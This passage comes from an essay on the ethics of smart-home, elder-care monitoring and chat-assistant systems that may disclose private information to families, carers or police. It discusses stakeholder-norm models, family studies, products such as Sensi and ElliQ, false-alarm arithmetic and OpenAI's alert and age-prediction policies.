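4. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation at hand.

In the speaker example, the first level produces three conflicting recommendations. Legal norms require the maker's device to comply with the law, the users' norms favour privacy, and the maker wants to collect data without permission. The second level reduces these to two positions: collect data and report the threat, or protect the users' privacy.

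Combining the norms then makes matters worse, because it creates a new obligation. The maker regards a company registered in Norway as doing business there legally, and the law requires any company doing so to follow the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Together, these norms require a company registered in Norway to follow the regulation, so the program now has three positions to choose from.

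The rules at the fourth level determine what the speaker does. They rank the law above the maker whenever a device collects data, and above the users whenever the device detects the danger. The speaker therefore obeys the law and the privacy regulation, and reports the danger. Without such a danger, the rules rank the users above the law.

If the smart home used these rules, the teenager's marijuana would not count as a danger to society, so the family would outrank the law. The parents' argument would defeat the law's, and the house would not call the police, reversing the 2019 result. This seems right for a minor offence. Liao and colleagues doubted that anyone would buy a device that reported every legal violation, and noted that human societies do not pursue every violation.

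The earlier version assumed a ranking of values that decided the outcome. The new version relies instead on rules for which stakeholder takes precedence, but someone still has to write those rules. To limit abuse, a stakeholder cannot gain precedence merely by asserting its own opinion that the conditions for it are met. The rules are also easier to discuss than a ranking of values, because a family can picture the situation in which each rule applies.

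In an extended abstract of the same work, Liao, Pardo and colleagues argue that the stakeholders can change during a system's life, so the program should be able to add or remove them. That is a reason not to settle every case before the house goes on sale. The teenager will turn 18, his parents may separate, and a lodger may take his room. A rule that lets the parents hear about smoke in that room would then need a new justification or have to be removed.

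### What parents and teenagers want

Evidence from families helps supplement the teenager's one claim. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) worked with 13 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 13 to 15. They first interviewed each parent and child separately for 20 minutes. A week later, the pairs returned for a two-hour session in which each person took the other's point of view and imagined how future AI agents could help at home. The participants then listed the data such agents would need, rated their own comfort with sharing it, and drew up guidelines for their family.

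The families imagined agents in familiar caring roles: a household manager, a private tutor and a family therapist. They described safety as part of this work and did not ask for a separate safety guard. The manager would screen e-mails for scams or notice that someone had left the stove on, and the therapist would help a child who was being bullied online.

One of the 13 families suggested a case close to the marijuana one, in which the manager would alert the mother if her child bought beer through her online shopping account. That alert is easier to defend than one about smoke in a bedroom, because the mother has a claim to know what anyone buys with her account. Since only one family raised the idea, it is weak evidence that parents in general want such reports.

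The therapist's role supports the opposite conclusion. A 15-year-old girl said she could talk to an AI every day but sometimes found it difficult to talk to her parents about messages with friends. One mother thought her son might ask an AI what to do about unwanted sexual pictures if he didn't know how to raise the subject with her. A 13-year-old boy, however, called a "talking buddy" stupid. Children wanted a say in how their parents received information about their safety, and both children and parents wanted to keep talking to each other directly.

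A single system can't easily both listen to a teenager's worries and report his drinking, because he will soon stop telling it anything. Wen and colleagues therefore propose several agents with separate boundaries and four privacy principles: memory segregation, conversational consent, selective data sharing and progressive memory management. For the teenager who smokes, segregation could mean that what he tells the therapist agent about drugs never reaches the household manager agent. Consent could mean that the therapist agent asks him before it passes anything on. Selective sharing might let his mother learn that he wants to talk to her without learning why, and progressive memory management could keep a record of one evening's smoking from lasting into his adulthood.

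These proposals are sensible, but they suit what a teenager says better than what a sensor detects. Some chat assistants can already alert parents, but those alerts start with something the child chose to type. The teenager makes no such choice when a sensor detects the smoke, and the system already has the information by the time it could ask for his consent. Consent also cannot be an absolute condition. In one session, a mother imagined an agent checking for a bottle of pills near an unconscious teenager, and nobody would want that agent to wait for his permission before calling for help.

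The study has the usual limits of small design workshops. Ten of the 13 parents were white, most had at least a bachelor's degree, and all the families were discussing hypothetical agents. The children also spent most of the second session with a parent in the room, which probably made them less willing to defend a teenager's right to smoke in secret.

In a workshop study for *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) introduced six families to social robots and asked how they would want a robot to handle information in various situations. Parents and children differed in how comfortable they were with a robot collecting and sharing information. Parents tended to adopt their child's decision in matters where they expected children to have more say, such as finishing homework or tidying up toys, or when the child gave a reason they found acceptable.

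Parents would hardly expect a child to make decisions about drugs, and Levinson and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. Still, their second finding is relevant to the smart home. If parents respond to reasons, a child needs the chance to give some, and an instant alert takes that chance away. The house could instead tell the teenager what it has detected and give him until the next evening to tell his parents himself, so they would still find out.

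Teenagers aren't the only people who worry that a shared device will pass on their secrets. In interviews for *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of privacy concerns about social robots in the home, about half the participants feared that a robot with several users would leak their data to the others. Most also worried about children using social robots, partly because the robots would record them. A parent who dislikes the idea of a company recording their child may not have considered that the child also dislikes the idea of the parent doing so.

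Monitoring can also fail to keep a teenager safe. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which parental controls led children to resist or evade them, and in which excessive monitoring strained relations with parents. A teenager who knows that the house reports smoke can smoke somewhere else, perhaps by a road or with people his parents have never met. For marijuana, the best design may be sensors that warn everyone about fire and carbon monoxide but never try to identify drugs. The house would then have no detected drug use to disclose or conceal. The parents would lose some information, but they would be no worse off than parents in an ordinary home, who have to notice the smell themselves.

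### When someone else is in danger

Suppose the microphones in the same house pick up a man threatening to hurt his wife. Mill's principle allows acting against him to protect her, and doing so is not paternalistic. His claim to privacy is also weak, because he cannot reasonably complain that the threat was disclosed outside the family.

But calling the police may be paternalistic towards her. If she has said she doesn't want the police, calling them would override her decision for her own good. She may know that he will be home again by morning and angrier than before, or she may be planning to leave on Friday while he is at work. A system that has heard only one evening's quarrel doesn't have this information.

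However, her refusal may not be voluntary. If she says that everything is fine while her husband is standing next to her, the house learns little about what she wants. Soft paternalism allows the house to check if it can do so safely, for example by sending a question to her own phone when he is out. She could also agree a code word in advance that makes the house call for help. If he is threatening a child, the house should call without waiting for her agreement, because a child cannot be expected to weigh the risks of a police visit. It should also do so if her life is in immediate danger, because she could not reconsider her refusal if she died.

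The norms written for the marijuana case would work badly when someone in the home is violent. Under those norms, the house alerts the parents and does not contact the police. If one of the parents is the violent one, the house would warn him and shield him from the police. The 2019 design treats the family as one stakeholder, which is harmless as long as its members want roughly the same thing. But in a violent home, the man who set up the system may have entered every norm on the family's behalf.

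The rules for the smart speaker have a similar gap. They put the law above the users only if there is a grave danger to society, and below them otherwise. A man beating his wife does not threaten society at large, so a literal reading would leave the matter to the household. Liao and colleagues mention two exceptions that would help. One gives the law precedence when a situation is life-threatening. The other, modelled on professional confidentiality, allows disclosure when clients are a threat to themselves or others. A household system would do well to treat threats to oneself and threats to others separately, since Mill's principle covers only threats to others.

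Liao and colleagues also recognise that stakeholders may dispute whether a situation is life-threatening at all. This is likely to be the main difficulty for a home system, because shouting may come from a quarrel, a football match or a film. Suppose, for illustration, that serious violence occurs on one night in a thousand, and that the system detects 90 per cent of violent nights and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. Over 100,000 nights across many homes, it would detect 90 of the 100 violent nights and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 12 would be genuine.

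If each alarm brought the police, most visits would be to families in which nothing had happened, and officers might start to take the calls less seriously. False alarms would do much less harm if they led to a discreet question instead. The system could reserve direct calls for stronger evidence, such as a scream for help or the code word.

Who should be able to read a record also depends on what it contains. A log of whom a robot serves first works best if everyone in the home can read it. A log showing that a woman asked for help at 11 p.m. could put her in danger if her husband can read it. A teenager who tells an AI therapist that his father hits him could be in similar danger if his father can read the conversation. Keeping it out of the household manager's memory, as Wen and colleagues' first principle suggests, would then help keep him safe as well as spare him embarrassment. The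 alert that might protect him has to go to someone outside the house, because the parent on the system's contact list may be the person he is afraid of.

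## Monitors and companions in older people's homes

When a son, daughter or care agency puts a monitor in an older person's home, they are monitoring an adult, whereas parents who install sensors in a teenager's room are at least responsible for a child. Companies already sell such systems, so their contracts, their advertising and users' experiences can supplement the invented cases in earlier sections.

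### An audio monitor and the word "fall"

Steven Blum lives 5,000 miles from his 86-year-old father, who wants to stay in his own house. When the family began to worry in 2024 that his father would fall, Blum defended his father's choice to stay. A friend agreed, saying, "When I'm old, I'd like the right to fall down." Blum still installed Sensi, an AI system that listens for signs of trouble. Rowlands (2026) summarised Blum's article, *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, under the same title. Blum wrote the article for Architectural Digest, as part of a series produced with Wired.

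According to Blum, Sensi flagged his father as a fall risk. It later sent the carers a private exchange because his father had used the word "fall". Blum had asked for his father's consent, but his father did not remember anyone telling him that the device listened. Even so, his father found Sensi "pretty weird" but "worth it", according to The Hustle's *How age tech is keeping grandma out of a nursing home*.

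Sensi uses small audio pods that plug into wall sockets. Home Halo (2026), an American care company that adopted the system in June, puts three in each home. The software learns what is normal there, then looks for departures such as a cry, a suspected fall or a change in routine. When it finds one, it saves audio clips and a transcript and sends the care agency an alert with recommended actions for the family, according to Sensi.AI's *Unique Intelligence for the Care Network*.

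With Sensi's passive monitor, the occupant doesn't have to wear, charge or press anything. Romi Gubes, Sensi's co-founder and chief executive, explained in Globes' *Sensi.AI* (June 2026) that some older people can't act when they need help and others don't want to inconvenience their families. The first is a good reason for a passive device, since an unconscious man can't press a button. The second is weaker, because a man who could press the button and doesn't may have decided he would rather manage alone, and a passive monitor treats him the same way as the unconscious man.

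### What the microphones record

Families receive conflicting descriptions of what Sensi captures. Comfort Keepers' *No Cameras, No Compromises*, a page by a care agency in Memphis, says that the system is "not designed to capture or store general conversation". Sensi.AI's *Care Unfiltered* claims that "no ambient personal content passes through". But Gubes told Globes that the recordings cover "everything that is said". Sensi.AI's *Terms and Conditions* (2026) include a sample notice for agencies to give their staff, which warns that the devices may record conversations "regardless of the conversation's nature".

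These descriptions may refer to different stages. The microphones have to pick up every sound so that the software can find the few that matter, and the software may then keep only what triggers it. But this would not have reassured Blum's father, whose general conversation went to his carers once he used one particular word.

The trigger is also unclear. Comfort Keepers describes "sounds and keywords", while Sensi.AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a model that recognises sentiment "independent of specific keywords". An occupant could not work out from these pages how to keep a conversation private.

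Sensi's sample wording for users tells them not to install the system in bedrooms or bathrooms. Yet Gubes gave Globes the example of detecting a urinary infection from how often, when and for how long someone uses the bathroom, and Blum reported that the device picked up his father's toilet flushes. A pod in the hallway can comply with the rule and still pick up much of what the rule is meant to protect. The company's press release *Sensi.AI Expands Care Intelligence Platform to Senior Living Communities* (2026) even advertises continuous assessment "across every resident room", and in many such communities a resident's room is also a bedroom.

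### Who buys the monitor

Gubes said Sensi sells to care companies because they can act on an alert at any hour. This makes sense, since a son 5,000 miles away can't help his father off the floor. But she also said if the recordings show families that a patient is in distress for many hours a day, "they will be willing to purchase a more extensive service package". Home Halo gives its clients the system for free and expects it to help families understand when they may need additional care.

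An agency that sells care by the hour therefore receives the evidence that a client needs more hours. That evidence may be sound, but if the agency also decides how much distress warrants a call to the family, it earns more by setting the threshold low. In terms of the weighted sum, it profits from giving safety a high weight and loses nothing when the client's privacy suffers.

The labels a monitor uses also matter. Home Instead's *What Sensi AI Can Detect* (2026), a flyer from another care company, lists "care resistance", such as refusing medication, alongside reduced activity and trouble with showering. The Andersons' medication robot at least counted a report to the doctor as a loss of autonomy, whereas the flyer presents a refusal as one more thing to detect. A report could still help a woman whose tablets make her dizzy, if it prompts a nurse to ask why she refused them. But the word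 "resistance" makes the nurse less likely to ask, because it implies that the help was right and the woman is the problem.

Sensi's contract gives the occupant little protection. It makes the agency "solely responsible" for obtaining consent and gives the agency's clients no rights. The company also says it is not an emergency response system and tells agencies not to rely on its "insights" for clinical or other decisions about patients. That is hard to reconcile with advertising alerts that come with recommended actions. A client who objects to an alert would have to complain to the agency, which chose the monitor and may sell more care because of it.

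In its August press release, Sensi claimed that its customers average 22 per cent fewer hospitalisations and that residents stay twice as long. The release describes no comparison group, so the figures can't show whether Sensi caused these results. Agencies that buy monitors may differ from others in staffing or in their clients' health. A planned pilot of more than 500 units, backed by a Medicaid innovation fund in Tennessee, could produce better evidence if the state asked for a comparison group and a count of false alarms.

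### A companion that asks first

Intuition Robotics designed ElliQ, a talking tabletop device, for older people who live alone and have little company. It starts conversations, keeps track of medication and offers to set up calls. It can also notify a carer on its own if the user isn't feeling well, according to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led by a researcher at the Hastings Center for Bioethics.

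While developing ElliQ, its makers discussed whether a carer who had paid for the device should have a right to the data it recorded. They decided that the user should control the data, and the company's code of ethics promises to share it only with her "explicit and specific permission". If a daughter wants her mother to walk more, she can suggest this as a goal, but ElliQ asks the mother first and promotes the goal only if she agrees. Health professionals can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions, once the user has connected them.

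ElliQ is also supposed to recognise when a guest is present and avoid mentioning the user's medication. A monitor that listens for anomalies has no comparable feature, and it analyses a visitor's voice along with every other sound. Some of the contrast with Sensi, however, comes from the two products' different tasks. Unlike a companion, a device meant to help someone who has lost consciousness can't ask a question and wait for the answer, so it needs permission in advance.

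The company's code leaves the conflict between a user's wishes and her welfare unresolved. In the introduction, the company promises that her wishes "guide all interactions and decision making". A principle added in 2026 requires the AI to act in her best interest and to promote changes in her behaviour, while her wishes should govern its unprompted recommendations "when possible". It is unclear which of these applies to a woman who wants to spend the whole afternoon in her armchair. This matters little if ElliQ drops the subject when she declines to move, but it would matter a great deal if her refusal were treated as a sign that she was unwell and led to a message to her carer.

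Berlinger and colleagues analysed the company's documents, so their preprint is evidence of what the company intends, not of how ElliQ behaves in people's homes. The seven authors include the company's chief executive and its product lead, and two of the seven helped write the documents.

Evidence about users comes mainly from New York, where the state's Office for the Aging began giving ElliQ to older people in 2022. ElderLawAnswers, a legal information site, summarises the results as high engagement and self-reported benefits, including less loneliness. The state paid for the robots, so its officials had some interest in a good result, though less than the maker did. People who accept and keep a talking robot are also likely to be those who enjoy it. Even a large fall in loneliness would not show whether ElliQ notifies carers at the right times. Washington State's Medicaid programme began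 reimbursing ElliQ in 2026, so more people may soon receive one through a public body.

### Dolls and speakers in South Korea

Local governments and welfare centres in South Korea have placed thousands of talking devices with older people who live alone. One is Hyodol, a soft doll that looks and talks like a small grandchild. It reminds its owner about meals and tablets, and if its sensor detects no movement for a set time, it alerts a care worker. With smart speakers from the telecoms company SK Telecom, the occupant has to call out for help himself. The speaker then connects him to a control centre whose staff can send an ambulance. SK Telecom has credited this service with hundreds of rescues.

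The two triggers fail in different situations. A spoken call leaves the decision with the occupant, but it doesn't help someone who is unconscious or too confused to remember the phrase. A movement sensor covers those people, but only after the set time has passed, and it may also raise a false alarm when the occupant has gone to stay with her sister. Having both would cover more emergencies, and the occupant could choose a long delay for the sensor because she could call out in the meantime.

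The rescue figures should be read with caution because they come from the company that supplies the speakers. Some of the people it counts could have reached a telephone, and the total doesn't show how many calls were unnecessary. A count of each would help a local government decide whether to buy more speakers or pay for more visits.

### Imagining a younger user

A doll that talks like a grandchild may comfort a lonely woman, but it may also reflect the idea that old people are like children. The philosophers Cristina Voinea, Tenzin Wangmo and Constantin Vica argue that such ideas can make AI for aged care paternalistic. Practical Ethics' *Paternalistic AI*, a summary of their paper, begins with a thirty-year-old who comes home from work and takes a long bath. After half an hour, alarms go off because sensors have alerted her family that she has been in the bathroom too long. When she then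 pours a glass of wine, her digital assistant warns her that it is bad for her health and could affect her life insurance, and that her family and doctor will be notified unless she puts the wine back and goes to bed.

Most readers will find this outrageous, and Voinea and colleagues then ask them to imagine that the woman is eighty. Their explanation for the difference in reactions has three steps:

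1. Stereotypes present older people as warm and likeable but also as incompetent, forgetful and fragile.
2. This combination produces pity and a wish to help, which lead people to take decisions away from them.
3. The stereotypes enter an AI system through its designers' beliefs, through the way companies portray older users, and through the data the system collects and processes.

The third step doesn't require ill will. According to Globes, Sensi spent two years gathering information with a chain of retirement homes before it developed its model. If staff in those homes treated being up at 3 a.m. as a cause for concern, a model trained on their judgements could flag a healthy man who has always read at night. This example is speculative, but a designer can test for the problem by comparing alerts with what occupants consider normal.

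AI could also correct stereotypes. The head of Resthaven, a Michigan organisation that uses Sensi, said in the August press release that the recordings let staff see residents as individuals without relying on "my implicit bias, or stereotypes". A baseline for each home is a sensible safeguard against stereotypes, since it compares someone who reads at night with his own habits. But if a widower starts staying up late, he may be ill or he may have met someone, and the baseline can't show whether the change is anyone else's business.

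Comparing an older occupant with a thirty-year-old helps expose double standards, but a thirty-year-old doesn't face the same dangers as most eighty-year-olds. Falls are the leading cause of injury-related death among Americans aged 65 and over, according to a federal health agency cited in WTOP News' *Technology to Prevent Falls for Seniors* (2026). A fairer comparison is with a thirty-year-old who has epilepsy and could drown if she had a seizure in the bath. She might well want a bath alarm, and would expect to choose how long it waits before calling for help and whom it calls. She would still object to a report about her wine drinking. This comparison therefore allows some monitoring that the original would rule out, but age alone still doesn't justify any monitoring.

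### Monitoring as the price of staying at home

Defenders of monitoring can reply that, unlike the thirty-year-old, many older people would otherwise have to move into a nursing home, which would restrict their freedom much more than a microphone in the hall. Staff would decide when they eat, and strangers would come into their rooms. Blum found studies in which people who moved to nursing homes had steeper cognitive decline. Those studies don't establish that the homes caused it, because people often move when they are already declining, but most families already know that their older relative would rather stay at home.

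George Demiris, who leads a centre for AI and healthy ageing funded by the US National Institutes of Health, said in Scientific American's *How AI-powered ‘smart homes’ could transform care for people with dementia* that technology could promote the independence of people in cognitive or functional decline. Congdon (2026), in *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?*, reported on a Canadian system with the same aim. Neither is evidence that a monitor has kept anyone out of an institution.

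The argument that a monitor can keep someone out of a nursing home succeeds when the person really would have to move, the monitor would prevent or delay the move, and nothing less intrusive would work as well. Each condition can fail. A family may threaten a move to a nursing home without planning to pay for one. A woman whose main difficulty is dressing herself needs someone to help her, which a monitor can't do. A man who trips on the bathroom step may need only a handrail and an alarm pendant, which doesn't monitor conversations.

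A monitor could also hasten a move to a nursing home. A daughter who might have known about one fall in a year now has a list of bad nights, groans and suspected stumbles, and at the next family meeting the list becomes a reason to move her father. He may be no worse than he was a year ago, but he now has to explain away every entry.

The possibility of being moved to an institution also affects consent. In Draper and Sorell's focus groups, a paid carer would have told an older man to accept fall alerts or lose the support that kept him at home. Agreeing under those conditions can still be rational, and Blum's father may have been right that Sensi was worth it. But such agreement shows only that a person prefers the monitor to the alternative offered. A family could learn more by offering several ways to stay at home, such as a pendant, a daily telephone call or a monitor that runs only at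 night.

### Why most fall alarms are false

A monitor's value also depends on how often it is wrong. A hypothetical system monitors 1,000 homes, each with one older person, and two of these people fall on an average day. The system detects 95 per cent of falls, and each day it raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the homes where nobody has fallen.

- Real alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a day
- False alarms: 998 × 0.01 = 9.98 a day
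- All alarms: 1.9 + 9.98 = 11.88 a day
- Share that are real: 1.9 ÷ 11.88 = about 16 per cent

So about 12 alarms go off each day, and about five in every six are false. Most are false because falls are rare, as violent nights were in the smart-home example. Even a small error rate across the 998 homes where nobody falls produces more alarms than the two falls can. A single occupant would have a fall about every 500 days and a false alarm about every 100.

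The next table shows what would happen if the designers improved different parts of the system. In the last row, the device first asks the occupant whether he is all right. We assume that occupants cancel nine in ten false alarms, and also one in five real ones because they have got up and want no help.

| Version | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.90 | 9.98 | 16% |
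| Detects every fall | 2.00 | 9.98 | 17% |
| False alarms in only 0.1% of homes | 1.90 | 1.00 | 66% |
| Asks the occupant first | 1.52 | 1.00 | 60% |

Detecting every fall barely changes the share. Asking the occupant first changes it almost as much as cutting the error rate tenfold, and needs only a loudspeaker and a microphone. It also gives the occupant back part of the decision. But someone who is confused or embarrassed may cancel an alarm he needs, so the device could check on him again after a few minutes.

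The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the occupant falls. Louis, the man in Draper and Sorell's scenario, falls about once a week, so with the original error rates about 94 per cent of the alarms from his home would be real. In the home of a woman who falls once in several years, the same device would produce mostly false alarms. A care agency that installs it free for every client will place it mostly in homes where it performs badly. Even in Louis's home, most alarms would call his relatives when he didn't need them, since he can usually get up with his robot's help.

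Buyers need to know how many falls a monitor misses and how many false alarms a household should expect in a year, and they can't work out either from an advertised accuracy figure. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Sensi has claimed 85 to 90 per cent accuracy for its audio model, compared with barely 60 per cent for general ones. A broken monitor that never raised an alarm would miss every fall, yet it would be right about 998 of the 1,000 homes every day, an accuracy of 99.8 per cent.

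### What a false alarm costs

In the invented example, the original system would miss only one fall every ten days across all 1,000 homes. Three or four false alarms a year would be easy to accept if each meant no more than a short telephone call for the occupant, since the system could spare someone the hours that Louis once spent on the floor.

Some false alarms do more harm. If a resident misses a telephone call because he is in the garden, the fire service may break down his door, or a carer may let herself in later, while he is undressing. An unneeded ambulance can be expensive in some countries, and its crew might have been needed elsewhere. Carers, like the police, may also start to take the alarms less seriously.

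An audio monitor can invade privacy in a way that a pendant doesn't. Carers who receive a false alert from a pendant learn only that someone might have fallen, but the false alert from the monitor in Blum's father's home gave his carers part of a private conversation. Marking the alert as false doesn't undo that, because they have already heard or read it.

The occupant may also change how he lives. If he learns that the word "fall" triggers a telephone call, he may stop using it, even when he wants to tell a friend that he nearly slipped on the stairs. He might move about less to avoid making strange noises, which would weaken his legs and make a real fall more likely. And when he tells his daughter that nothing happened, she has to decide whether to trust him or the monitor. After a few such conversations, he may feel watched and distrusted in his own house.

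As with suspected violence, the AI should respond to weak evidence only by asking a question. It should wait for something stronger, such as a loud thud followed by no answer, before making a call, and for stronger evidence still before prompting a forced entry. An alert such as "Possible fall in the kitchen, no reply" is enough to send someone round, so the AI can leave out the recording unless the carer needs it.

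### Consent that fades with memory

Blum asked for his father's consent, but his father later forgot what he had been told. Forgetting doesn't always cancel consent. A man who agrees to an operation and later can't recall the conversation has still agreed to it, and the operation is over. But a monitor keeps listening every day, and continuing consent is meaningful partly because the person being monitored can withdraw it, which he can't do if he doesn't know the device is there.

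Sensi's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that users can turn the system off at any time but have no need to, because it is "completely transparent" until it detects an anomaly. "Transparent" seems to mean unnoticeable. The page also says the system suits people with dementia, but an unnoticeable monitor is especially bad for someone with a poor memory, because nothing in the room reminds them of what they agreed to.

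ElliQ's designers faced a related problem, that users might come to think of the robot as human. They had it remind users that it is a robot, especially if it detects confusion. A monitor could likewise announce once a week, in plain words, that it is listening, who receives its alerts and how to switch it off. A label beside each pod would help between announcements. A voice from the wall might frighten some people with dementia, so it would be better for a carer to mention the device to them during a visit.

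These reminders would also give the occupant regular chances to object. If he understands the answer and wants the microphones off, they should be switched off, even if he agreed to them in March. If he objects on some days and agrees on others, the carer should find out what bothers him. He may not mind the microphone in the hall but hate the one near his armchair, where he talks to his friends on the telephone. Once he lacks the capacity to decide, his earlier consent is still useful evidence of what he wanted, but consent to a fall detector doesn't cover recording his conversations.

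Families can prepare for this while he still remembers. He could say which sounds may trigger an alert, who may hear a recording, and what should happen if the device later seems to distress him. He could also name someone outside the care agency to review the arrangement every few months, since the agency has a commercial reason to continue it.

Visitors and carers also need to know about the microphones. According to Hogan Lovells' *Audio and video monitoring of patients in the U.S., EU, and UK*, hospitals and nursing facilities that record patients have to notify staff and visitors, and may need their explicit consent. Under Sensi's sample wording for private homes, a user who enables the system consents "for yourself and any other person entering your premises", though the same clause forbids recording anyone without that person's permission. An 86-year-old who has forgotten about the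 microphones can't warn his visitors, so a notice by the front door would protect them better than his consent on their behalf.

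## Chat assistants that can alert parents or the police

The family or care agency that installs a monitor usually decides who receives its alerts. The American company OpenAI makes that decision for ChatGPT, its chat assistant, which hundreds of millions of people use. If someone types something alarming, OpenAI can leave the reply to the software, have its staff read the conversation, or tell a parent, a friend or the police. OpenAI has changed its rules for these decisions repeatedly since August 2025, partly because of a mass shooting in Canada, and governments have begun to write their own rules.

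### Threats to others and threats to oneself

In August 2025, OpenAI treated threats to others differently from talk of suicide, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). If its systems detected a user planning to harm someone else, a small team of reviewers read the conversation and could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. A user who talked about suicide got the details of a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. OpenAI did not refer these cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations.

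Conversations about hurting someone else are just as private, so privacy alone can't explain why the rule treats them differently from conversations about hurting oneself. The rule makes sense only if danger to others outweighs privacy and danger to oneself does not, which is close to Mill's view. A soft paternalist would be less satisfied with it, because someone in an acute crisis may not be making a voluntary choice and may later be grateful that somebody stepped in, although sending the police is rarely the gentlest way to do that.

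Many people were angry at the news that conversations might reach the police, Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, the German technology site heise online asked OpenAI whether it scanned every conversation, including those of paying customers. It also wondered whether OpenAI would contact police where the user lives or where the company is based. Slashdot, a technology news site, warned of "swatting", in which someone could impersonate another person and type violent threats so that armed police raid the victim's home.

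OpenAI had earlier said only that it might notify the police. By April 2026, its policy was to notify them when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and pass a small number of serious cases on for deeper investigation. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no appeal against a referral to the police. Such an appeal would come too late if officers had already arrived.

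### How OpenAI describes the conflict

Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company's principles on these three matters conflict. He wanted the law to protect conversations with an AI as much as those with a doctor or a lawyer. But he said staff might review conversations that involved threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or dangers to society at large. He also wanted adults to be able to use ChatGPT as they liked within very broad limits. For example, an adult writing a story that depicts a suicide should get help with it.

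For teenagers, Altman put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with them even for a story. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

The comparison with doctors is a good argument for confidentiality, because people who fear exposure tell their doctors less. It is a weaker argument for OpenAI's power to break that confidentiality. A doctor who does so usually knows the patient and may have to justify the decision to a professional regulator, while an OpenAI reviewer reads a stranger's messages and answers to an employer.

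Altman's description of the policy for teenagers sounds like strict priority for safety, but the product OpenAI released is more of a compromise. Parents can't read their children's conversations, and teenagers can end the arrangement whenever they like. Neither concession fits a rule that always puts safety first, but both can be defended on safety grounds, because a teenager who expects his parents to read everything may take his worst thoughts to a service with no safeguards.

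The ranking also changes on a user's eighteenth birthday, although decision-making capacity develops gradually. A company can hardly assess that capacity for every user, so age is a practical substitute, though a crude one for a thoughtful 17-year-old or a 19-year-old in crisis.

### Guessing a user's age

To apply rules that depend on age, OpenAI began in January 2026 to estimate its users' ages with a model, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The estimate is based on how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the age the owner gave, and it can override a stated date of birth. When the company is not confident of someone's age, it applies its rules for teenagers, which restrict material such as graphic violence, romantic role play and depictions of self-harm.

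Moving a user into the teenage version restricts what they can do but does not alert a parent. An adult who is moved receives an e-mail and a prompt to prove their age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an outside company, Persona, then asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops estimating their age.

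TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version of ChatGPT, and that many minded having to give more personal details to get out. A 40-year-old novelist who wants help with a violent chapter must send a stranger a picture of her face or go without the help. Altman had accepted this loss of privacy for adults as worthwhile.

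Applying the teenage rules when a user's age is in doubt protects more teenagers but inconveniences more adults, and OpenAI decides how much doubt is enough. This approach is reasonable as long as an adult mistaken for a teenager only has to take a selfie. It would be much harder to defend if the same age estimate could trigger a message to someone's family.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025, but only for families that link their accounts. Either a parent or a teenager aged 13 to 17 can send the invitation to link, and the other has to accept. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off features such as voice or image generation.

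The first alerts covered self-harm. When software detects possible signs of it, a small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation, and OpenAI contacts the parent if the reviewers find signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, arguing in its launch post that alerting a parent was still better than staying silent.

The list of triggers has since grown. In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, excluding fiction, games, political discussion and general anger. In August, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* still listed only self-harm and these bans. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, reviewers could also alert a parent to behaviour that "may be associated with disordered eating". OpenAI was also gradually adding alerts for when a serious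 concern about violence leads ChatGPT to end a conversation or OpenAI to temporarily suspend an account.

Alerts about eating have a looser trigger than the original standard of acute distress. There is a case for this, because early help can matter a great deal with an eating disorder. But a girl may be skipping meals because her mother keeps commenting on her weight, and the alert would go to her mother. A reviewer who has read only the girl's side may know this, but can only notify the linked parent or do nothing.

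An alert describes the type of concern and any action OpenAI has taken against the account, but leaves out the conversation. This protects much of the teenager's privacy but gives the parent very little information. A father who learns that OpenAI has closed his son's account over violence can't tell whether the boy described a violent plan or made a tasteless joke that a reviewer misread, and OpenAI's support staff won't show him the transcript.

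Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) pointed out that a teenager can therefore end a parent's oversight. The parent receives a notice when this happens, and a parent who controls the phone can pressure the teenager to link the accounts again. Even so, this teenager has more say than the one in the smart home, who could not switch off the air sensor.

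Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. If a boy's parents are separated and one of them frightens him, he can protect himself by inviting the other, but he loses that protection if the parent he fears insists on being linked instead.

OpenAI's plan to contact the authorities has remained less definite than its alerts to parents. When it launched the controls, it was still deciding when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent. On its November help page, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves and does not describe making such a call itself over a teenager's self-harm. If a suicidal teenager has never linked an account with a parent's, OpenAI has no parent on record to alert.

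### A contact chosen in advance

Adults can now choose someone to receive an alert about them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature in May. It works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software later detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify this person. It also encourages the user to contact them first and suggests how to begin.
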